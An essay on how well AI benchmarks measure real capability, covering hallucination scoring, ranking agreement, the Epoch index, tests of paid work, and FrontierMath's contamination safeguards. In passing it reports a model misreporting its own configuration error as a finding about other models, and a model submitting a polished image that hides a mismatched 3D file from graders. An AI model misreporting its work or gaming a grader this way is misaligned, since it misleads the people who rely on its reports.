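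Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The other guesses and gets 10 of them right, so it scores 70% and ranks higher, although it has also given 30 wrong answers. If the benchmark subtracted one point for each wrong answer, the model that guessed would score 40 and the other would score 60.

An earlier version of the argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reviews ten influential benchmarks. Nine of them, including GPQA, MuSR and SWE-bench, give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its marking guide, "I don't know" may still score below an answer that contains errors. When a language model does the marking, it may also accept a convincing bluff as correct.

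The proposed remedy is to tell the model, within each question, how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has a chance *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points, and 90% means 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for the 75% threshold, but its own formula makes it 3.) Some human exams have worked like this, including older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to change the established benchmarks, because a developer whose model does well on a separate test of hallucination may still lose its place on all the others.

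The mathematics proves that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that tests do not directly cause hallucinations, and a developer that values honesty can accept a lower rank. The right threshold also depends on the task. A wrong guess does little harm when a program can check the answer immediately, but a great deal when a patient acts on it.

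### The case for benchmarks

Hardt accepts most of these criticisms but still calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Image recognition improved enormously even though researchers tuned their models to public test sets for years. His explanation is that inaccurate scores can still rank models correctly. A correct ranking is enough for progress, because researchers who keep adopting the better of two methods will improve without knowing exactly how good either one is.

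The best evidence comes from a replication of ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers on the same platform to check the labels. Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the order hardly changed:

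| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Better models tended to lose slightly less accuracy on the new images. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test images, later models should have lost the most, since their designers had seen the most results. New accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model that scored one point higher on the old test tended to score about 1.11 points higher on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were somewhat harder. When they built a test from the easiest images they had collected, the models almost exactly regained their original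 scores.

Hardt cites a more demanding check called ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its makers designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. So the winning designs were better at learning to recognise images, whichever images they learned from.

### Where the defence fails for language models

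In the ImageNot experiment, every model learned from the same training images, so differences in accuracy came from differences in design. Language model developers each choose their own training data, so one model can beat another on a test only because it was trained on similar material, then fall behind on the next test, where that training doesn't help.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) measured how closely 24 benchmarks agreed in their rankings of 61 models. Its measure, Kendall's *τ*, is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better roughly a quarter of the time. Agreement was not much higher between benchmarks on the same subject, averaging 0.55 in mathematics.

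The researchers then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's practice questions before testing it on that benchmark. The average *τ* rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks typically disagreed on the order of about one pair of models in eight. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and in mathematics the average *τ* rose to 0.84. Much of the original disagreement evidently came from unequal preparation.

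Many leaderboards also combine dozens of tests into one ranking, which creates a problem that ImageNet never had. Suppose model A beats model B on one test, B beats A on another, and the leaderboard averages their ranks, so they tie. Then someone adds a weaker model, C, which places between A and B on the first test and last on the second. A's average rank is now 1.5 and B's is 2, so A takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt warns that the more varied the tests are, the more sensitive a combined ranking becomes to irrelevant changes like this.

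Equal preparation makes it easier to choose a model to train further, but Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is still useful for judging a finished chatbot. Their study covered only models with public weights and up to 14 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot freely retrain the private models at the top of most leaderboards, so only the companies that own them could compare them this way.

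## Do high scores predict useful work?

Benchmarks agree better with one another when every model is given the same practice, but two benchmarks can agree closely and still both be poor guides to how well a model will do a job. To show that scores predict useful work, someone has to compare them with results on work that people would otherwise pay for, and several groups have now done this. Across generations of models, higher scores have gone with better work. Scores predict much less reliably how much of a job a model can finish, or which of two models with similar scores will do it better.

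### One number from 41 benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, relies on this pattern to merge 41 benchmarks into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average would not work, because few models have taken every test and the older tests are too easy to separate the newest models.

Epoch instead uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the expected score is

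score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 150 and the slope is 0.1, a model at 160 should score 73% and a model at 170 should score 88%. With a slope of 0.3, the same two models would score 95% and 99.8%, so the benchmark would saturate quickly. Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. According to its methodology page, it uses a Bayesian model to estimate the margin of uncertainty in the results.

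The index links benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. If model A scores 90% on an old test and 40% on a new one, the new test must be harder. If model B scores 70% on the new test, the index ranks B above A and predicts that B would also beat A on the old test, even if B has never taken it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the resulting scores over time to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

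The index's units are arbitrary, since adding 10 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150 (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

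A two-point lead on Epoch's index is no bigger than an ordinary revision, because Epoch refits the whole system as new results come in and a model's index can change after its release. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October, Fable 5.1 was at 166 in another issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

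### Why scores rise together

If one number can reproduce most of the scores, then the benchmarks share a common factor. Psychologists found something similar in human test results and have argued for a century about what it means. A general ability would make scores rise together, but so would greater resources, because a company with more chips, data and staff will tend to improve its model at everything at once, whether or not the skills are otherwise related. A common factor would also appear if developers all trained their models for the same styles of question, and those gains might not extend to useful work at all.

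A single scale also has to leave out some differences. Most people find the ARC grid puzzles easy but could only guess at GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many earlier models showed the opposite pattern. Whichever group a single scale ranks higher, the ranking will be wrong for one of the two tests.

The differences between leading models are smaller, but they might matter to a buyer. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra had a higher overall index than Fable 5.1 and a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 164 to Fable's 167 on the software engineering benchmarks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar weakness in Astra's successor on a separate test of professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on the test's 206 tasks, which covered 11 fields including chip design, finance and law, but it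 did badly at software engineering. A score in the relevant subject may therefore predict work better than the overall index does, although this is only one case.

### Epoch's own work

In October 2026, Epoch's researchers tried to automate their own jobs by giving six models 11 tasks of the kind their staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. They graded the output against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

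They add that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of that work. If a piece of work has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability, a model that meets each requirement 65% of the time would meet all ten about 1% of the time. That figure rises to 14% at 82% per requirement, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. Real requirements are not independent, but a model's average performance can improve a lot before people can stop checking its work.

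The models made some mistakes that few benchmarks would catch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, produced a chart with far too much information, whereas a staff designer had made a simple one.

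Epoch published a second round in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the capabilities index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

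The 17-point gap is evidence against using the index to choose between the best models. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the gap varied from task to task. If the standard deviation was 25 points and there were again 11 tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true difference could well be much smaller.

The choice of tasks also helps explain why none was fully automated. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain.

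### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Software allows a more direct comparison because an automatic grader and the people who would have to work with the code can judge the same solution. SWE-bench's graders have faults, but even a sound test checks only whether code works. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, examined whether solutions that pass would be good enough to use.

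One study recruited four developers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. According to daily.dev, they reviewed 296 AI-written changes, and the share they would have merged was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automatic grader. They rejected some changes for poor code quality, and others because the code broke something else or failed at its main purpose.

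Maintainers are also inconsistent. METR therefore mixed in human-written fixes that the projects had originally accepted, without telling the maintainers which were which. All of these fixes passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them, according to LeadDev. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

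METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting would probably help. The agents had only one try each, whereas developers usually get comments on a rejected change and a chance to revise it. The study also covered only four reviewers and three projects, and newer models may do better. METR saw signs that maintainer approval was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but considered this finding weaker than the main one.

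Some benchmark makers have started to include this kind of judgement in the grade. FrontierCode tests whether code is fit to merge. In the first results, the top model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on a set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest, according to AI Beat (2026). FrontierCode's grader accepted bad code 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro's did.

Code that a maintainer would accept may still not save anyone time. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, and the developers already knew their projects very well. METR's follow-up data the next year pointed towards a speed-up. By then, however, many developers were unwilling to do some of their work without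 AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. AI may have helped most on those tasks, so METR could not say with confidence how large the benefit was. As in the Oxford study of medical advice, testing the model alone would not have shown how well people did with its help.

### Tests built from paid work

Several benchmarks now consist of tasks that resemble paid work outside programming. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare three of them:

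| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Mercor | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts in 44 occupations | 480, written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | 240 real freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the output with a professional's | A language model checks it against a rubric | Experts compare the output with the work a client received |
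| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

All three scores are for the best models available in the same month. A reader who saw only the GDPval score might have concluded that AI could do most professional work, while one who saw only the Remote Labor Index score would have thought it could do hardly any.

The grading explains a little of the difference. GDPval's graders choose between the AI's output and a professional's, or declare a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. Brand and Burnham think the combined figure is more informative, because some professional work leaves little room for improvement. They also point out that nobody has explained how the graders learn to judge as a paying customer would, so a neat layout may count for more than it should.

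Differences between the tasks explain more of the gap in scores. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and everything the model needs is either supplied or expected to be on the web. A typical task is to prepare a price quotation from a customer's request and a spreadsheet. In APEX-Agents, the model has to find the relevant documents among files from unrelated clients and half-finished projects. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reports a top score of 24.0% in January, for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.2 close enough behind that the difference could be due to chance. The tasks were made harder with help from language models, so they may be less typical of the jobs than they look.

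The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, such as animating an advertisement or designing a ring. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and had been worth more than $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

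That rate has risen fast. The best result was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% the following July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for the newer figure is about 11% to 20%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reached 8.3% and 6.3%, and all three models beat every model tested before them. They had also improved on ordinary tests, so these results are some of the best evidence that benchmark progress carries over to paid work.

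The test set-up improved along with the models. In the first round, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, where necessary, a graphics processor. A second agent also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. The set-up evidently matters, but it can't explain all of the improvement, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and better software than the first models and still scored only about 4%.

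The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI agent. It calibrated the agent on four earlier systems, whose projects people had passed 3.3% of the time, and then had it grade two newer models. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, between two and three times as many as people did. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it, a mismatch that a grader would notice only by opening the 3D file.

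These projects also cast doubt on METR's time horizon, another popular measure of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. Time horizons and the Epoch index have both risen with each generation of models, so they would correlate even if they had little else in common. A closer match among models released at about the same time would be stronger evidence that the two are related. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything slightly better, which contradicts the time horizon's assumption that longer tasks are harder for models. Models could produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that people finish sooner, such as transcribing music.

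### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think these results fit a wider pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a program or a fixed answer can show whether the output is right, and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly and that the technology will transform society, but they expect the pace of that transformation to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the models improve.

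One reason to expect such a gap is that reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best on tasks that software can mark easily. Skills that are easy to train are therefore also easy to test, so scores tend to come from the areas in which models have improved most. In October, Epoch's staff saw models do better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents had to invent a way to improve the training of language models. The test compared their ideas with a recently published technique that the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

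This result is hard to classify. The task was verifiable in one sense, because the agents could measure exactly how well each idea worked, but they failed at deciding what to try. Mathematical proofs are also easy to check and can be extremely hard to find, yet models have found many that people could not. Verifiable tasks are therefore not always easy, and it may be more useful to ask how much feedback a model gets while it works towards an answer. The test also covered only one invention, and a different one might have suited the agents better.

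The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. The automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months, which suggests that AI is also improving at open-ended work. Scores on many verifiable benchmarks are now close to 100%, so the gap in percentage points can't grow much even if the gap in underlying skills does. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports impressions from daily use that support both sides. Mollick asked the model for the most impressive thing he could show his readers, with no further guidance, and judged the resulting video to be at the level of a human expert. He still calls the model only "almost" AGI because it falls well short of people on parts of many tasks, in ways that are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models.

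### Set-up or ability?

The usual reply is that tests of real work underestimate the models. Scaffolds can make a large difference, as they did to GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Brand and Burnham suspected that scaffolds also made the February scores on the work benchmarks too low. The APEX-Agents scaffold gave models 79 tools to manage, many of them wrappers for standard Python packages that the models probably already knew how to use. In the Remote Labor Index, agents had to use free substitutes for Photoshop and other programs that do not run on Linux.

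A second explanation is that models lack context that people have. An employee at Epoch knows what its readers expect and what an editor cut last month, while a model starts each task with a set of files. Maintainers also know unwritten preferences that an agent can't learn from a bug report. But the benchmarks also leave out context that would make the work harder. Brand and Burnham note that a model gets one complete set of instructions, with no client who changes their mind and no company policy to follow. They conclude that even perfect scores would mean that people delegate more tasks, not that AI could replace a whole profession.

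Grading errors could push the results either way. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of human fixes, which suggests that strict reviewers can make a model look worse. The AI judge of freelance work made models look much better than they were. Where people did the grading, the remaining gap is too large for harsh marking alone to explain.

Whether bad work comes from the model or its set-up makes little difference to someone choosing a model today, because the work is unusable either way. The distinction matters a great deal for forecasts, because a missing program or a badly written prompt can be fixed within weeks. The July results show how quickly scores can move when the models and the set-up improve together. It is less obvious how to fix an agent that mistakes its own error for a discovery. A separate critic helped with the freelance projects, but it relied on the same kind of judgement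 that the models lacked in Epoch's tests, where they preferred their own output to better human work. Testers could separate the two explanations by giving an experienced outsider exactly the same files, software and instructions as the model. If the outsider also failed, the missing context would be to blame.

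## Can a test be protected from memorisation?

A test built from real work can leak into training data as a school mathematics test can, and it costs far more to replace. Its makers can ask developers not to train on it, keep the questions secret, replace them regularly, or have software write new ones. A 2026 proposal would instead publish questions in a form that a model can answer but not learn from.

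### Canary strings and locked files

The easiest protection to add is a canary string, the unique code that lets developers find and delete benchmark files in their training data. It only works if developers search for it, and forum posts about a single question usually leave the code out, as do translations.

Outsiders can also look for signs that a model trained on a benchmark by asking it to complete the canary's code. A code of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a document containing it. That document may not be the benchmark, since people also quote canary strings when they write about them. A model that can't complete the code may still have trained on copies of the benchmark that left it out.

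Test makers can also encrypt the files so that web crawlers collect only scrambled text. But testers need the password, and makers often publish it next to the file. Encryption prevents accidental collection but doesn't stop a person, or an agent that can browse the web and run code, from opening the file on purpose. It also doesn't protect decrypted copies that someone posts elsewhere.

### FrontierMath and its funder

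Keeping the questions secret offers stronger protection. The test's makers run the models themselves and publish only the scores. Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, works roughly this way. The problems in its base set (Tiers 1–3) range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 50 problems in Tier 4 are at research level.

To finish Tier 4, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day retreat in 2025. Each had to bring a problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research, then work with colleagues from nearby fields to strengthen it until current AI strategies failed on it. Judges gave an award based partly on how long they expected AI to be unable to solve a problem. The participants signed a nondisclosure agreement, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret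 meeting*. A model answers each problem with a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number, so a program can grade it.

People who wrote problems for the base set had also promised secrecy, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email. Many did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 but did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, argued that contributors should have known who might use their problems.

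Epoch AI set out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 base problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal any of this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, replying to the LessWrong post, called the lack of openness a mistake and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

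Some readers replied that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by scoring every experimental model on them and keeping the changes that raised the score. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did this, and it could have done so without breaking a promise not to train on the problems.

Epoch withheld more of Tier 4. Two of the 50 problems are public. OpenAI could see 28 of the others with their solutions, and Epoch kept the remaining 20 completely private, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

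Testers have to send even withheld questions to the model, and a closed model runs on its developer's computers. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a test of GPT-5.2 Pro in which Epoch entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the withheld problems passed through OpenAI's systems, though without their solutions. Some companies offer services that keep no record of what customers send, but testers have to trust that the companies do this. When Epoch tested a DeepSeek model with public weights, it used another company's servers for data security.

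### From 6% to 97.6%

In July 2025, the best model on FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*), or three problems out of 48. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 97.6% on a revised version of the tier. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI systems had by then solved every problem in the tier at least once, and that Epoch had declared it saturated.

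One suspicion is that OpenAI's access inflated its scores. If so, its models should have done better on the 28 problems it could see. Epoch's results for three of them show the opposite. The GPT-5 Pro figures, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, count a problem as solved if the model got it right in either of two runs:

| Model | All 48 problems | 28 that OpenAI could see | 20 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
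| GPT-5 Pro | 17% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 25% | 55% |

If the two groups were equally hard, chance would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.4 Pro's about 7% of the time. The withheld problems may also be easier, which could hide a modest benefit from access. On Tiers 1–3, the same model scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the withheld ones, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

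Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 87.8% on the revised Tier 4, according to OpenAI's own table. Anthropic had no privileged access, so such access can't explain most of the rise.

The test also changed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version released in June, which addressed errors in 42% of the full set. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven. If no model could have passed any of those 19, the highest possible score on the old version was about 62%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% could then mean it had solved roughly 60% of the sound problems, and some of the later jump to more than 80% would have come from repairing the test.

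Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch also increased the number of tokens a model could use tenfold, because models were increasingly running out. Technical failures had also lowered some models' scores. In July 2025, for example, eight of Grok 4's 48 attempts ran into connection errors, and Epoch generally marked such attempts as wrong. The early scores may therefore have understated what models could do.

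A few solutions also took less mathematics than the authors intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Epoch allows models to search the literature, so the solution was legitimate, but it is better evidence of the model's research skills than of its ability to derive the result.

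These changes can't account for a rise of more than 90 points, so most of it probably reflects much better mathematical ability. It's less clear how far that skill extends beyond problems with short, checkable answers. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra ten new research problems that required written proofs, and it solved seven. But on the 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, none of which had a known solution, Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Someone had already solved every problem in Tier 4, so a model could score almost perfectly there and still fail at most open research problems.

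### Do secret tests last longer?

Secrecy may have protected FrontierMath's scores from large leaks, but Tier 4 still lasted only 14 months. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined how quickly 60 text benchmarks stopped being useful. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are near the highest any model has reached.

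Their index compares the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, with the standard error of that gap:

index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error

An index of 1 means all five models have the same score. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more "high", and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks don't distort the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 85%. Their formula gives a saturation index of 0.79, which counts as high, while the usual standard error gives 0.01, which counts as low. When they tried the usual version, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same category, although the order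 of the benchmarks changed little. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, a simple comparison of the counts would not have been statistically significant. The finding is a good reason to doubt that secrecy greatly delays saturation, but it can't show that private benchmarks saturate just as fast as public ones.

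Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, though this trend wasn't significant by itself. Larger benchmarks had lower scores on the index, partly because the formula includes the number of items.

If private tests do saturate at a similar rate, the simplest explanation is that leaks are not the main cause, and that models have improved enough for all the leading ones to pass a sound test. A second possibility is that private tests also leak, through funders, contributors or the records of earlier test runs. A third is that laboratories train for the type of task, which they can do without seeing any of the questions if they know the format. The FrontierMath results fit the first and third explanations better than the second, since Claude did nearly as well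 as Astra without OpenAI's access. Akhtar and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, because their index measures how close the top scores are, not whether leaks have inflated them.

A test can also leave little room for higher scores before its index is high. The index is only about 0.18 for the five Tier 4 scores in OpenAI's launch table, which range from 73.2% to 97.6%. Epoch still had good reason to call the tier saturated, because a better model could solve at most one more problem than Astra did.

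Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Anyone can read the tasks in SWE-bench, and several outside groups have published faults they found in them. Hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could examine most of FrontierMath, and its errors remained for about a year and a half. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that private testing limits how often people can run a test and raises the cost for developers of open models. A trusted third party can run the test instead, but then either the developer has to hand over its model or the third party has to send the developer the questions.

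### Fresh questions

Akhtar and colleagues recommend updating benchmarks regularly. LiveBench replaces some of its questions every few months and draws on recent material such as competitions, papers and news. LiveCodeBench records when each programming problem first appeared, so testers can use only those that appeared after a model's training cutoff. MathArena runs models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. The makers of all three can publish the questions after the test, so outsiders can check them.

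Testing a model on questions written after its training cutoff protects against memorisation only temporarily, because the new questions enter the next round of training data. The protection also depends on an accurate cutoff date that accounts for the data used in post-training. A new question may also closely resemble an old one.

ExploitBench is a security test in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Models might have read about these flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second set using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the old set and 39.0% on the new one, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drops don't measure memorisation. But they do show that a perfect score on the old set was a poor guide to performance on the newer flaws. The new set also separated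 the models better, with a gap of 33.5 points instead of 21.5.

Changing the questions makes it hard to measure progress. First Proof, which uses ten new problems in each batch, announced that "frontier systems improved" because OpenAI's model solved seven in October, two more than in the previous batch. The standard error of that 20-point difference is about 21 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it even if both batches were equally hard. Testers can partly solve this by running older models on each new batch, as long as companies keep those models available.

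### Questions written by software

A program can produce new questions whenever a tester needs them. The simplest method is to put new numbers into a template, as GSM-Symbolic does with school mathematics. The program can also calculate the right answers, so new questions take almost no work. But the questions all follow the same few patterns, and a model can learn a pattern without having seen the exact question, as Olmo 3 did with MuSR's stories.

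Language models can write more varied questions, but with a greater risk of errors. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters. Gemini first laid out the steps of a solution, each using an idea from the chapter, and then wrote a question that required those steps. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the steps, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch, and sent faulty questions back for repair.

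Experts then solved a random 10% of the questions themselves. They found errors in 3% of the machine-learning questions and in none of the questions on corporate or personal finance. Islam and colleagues compare this with published error rates for two human-written tests, 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. The checks took 118 hours, or about 24 minutes per question, so a fresh test takes little expert time only if its users trust the software enough to skip them.

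The questions also cover only three fields, in one format, and come from published textbooks that models may have trained on. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the models that later took the test. A model may find questions in its own style easier and may share the checker's blind spots.

### Questions that a model can answer but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues think developers will eventually train on any question available as text, so they propose publishing something other than the text. Their proposal relies on a difference between how language models answer questions and how developers train them.

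When a model processes a question, each of its layers turns every token into two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The model stores these in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the question again for each word of its answer. To start answering, it needs only the cache and one more list of numbers, the state of the question's last token just before the final layer. Training normally requires the text itself, because the model learns by predicting the text's tokens.

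Benchmark makers would therefore run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the cache, the final state and the correct answer, but not the question. A tester would load the cache and final state into the anchor model and let it write its answer. To test a different model, the tester would first translate them into that model's internal format. Research on joining the layers of different networks suggests that fairly simple mathematical transformations might be enough.

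The files would be large. For Llama 2 7B, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes, while the text itself takes less than a megabyte. Compression might reduce the cache to about 350 megabytes.

A bigger problem is that people may be able to recover the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct text from such caches, though these work much less well on newer model designs. Someone with the anchor model might only need to load the cache and tell the model to repeat the question. A developer could also keep the cache fixed and train a model to produce the published answer. The method would therefore be better at preventing accidental contamination than deliberate cheating.

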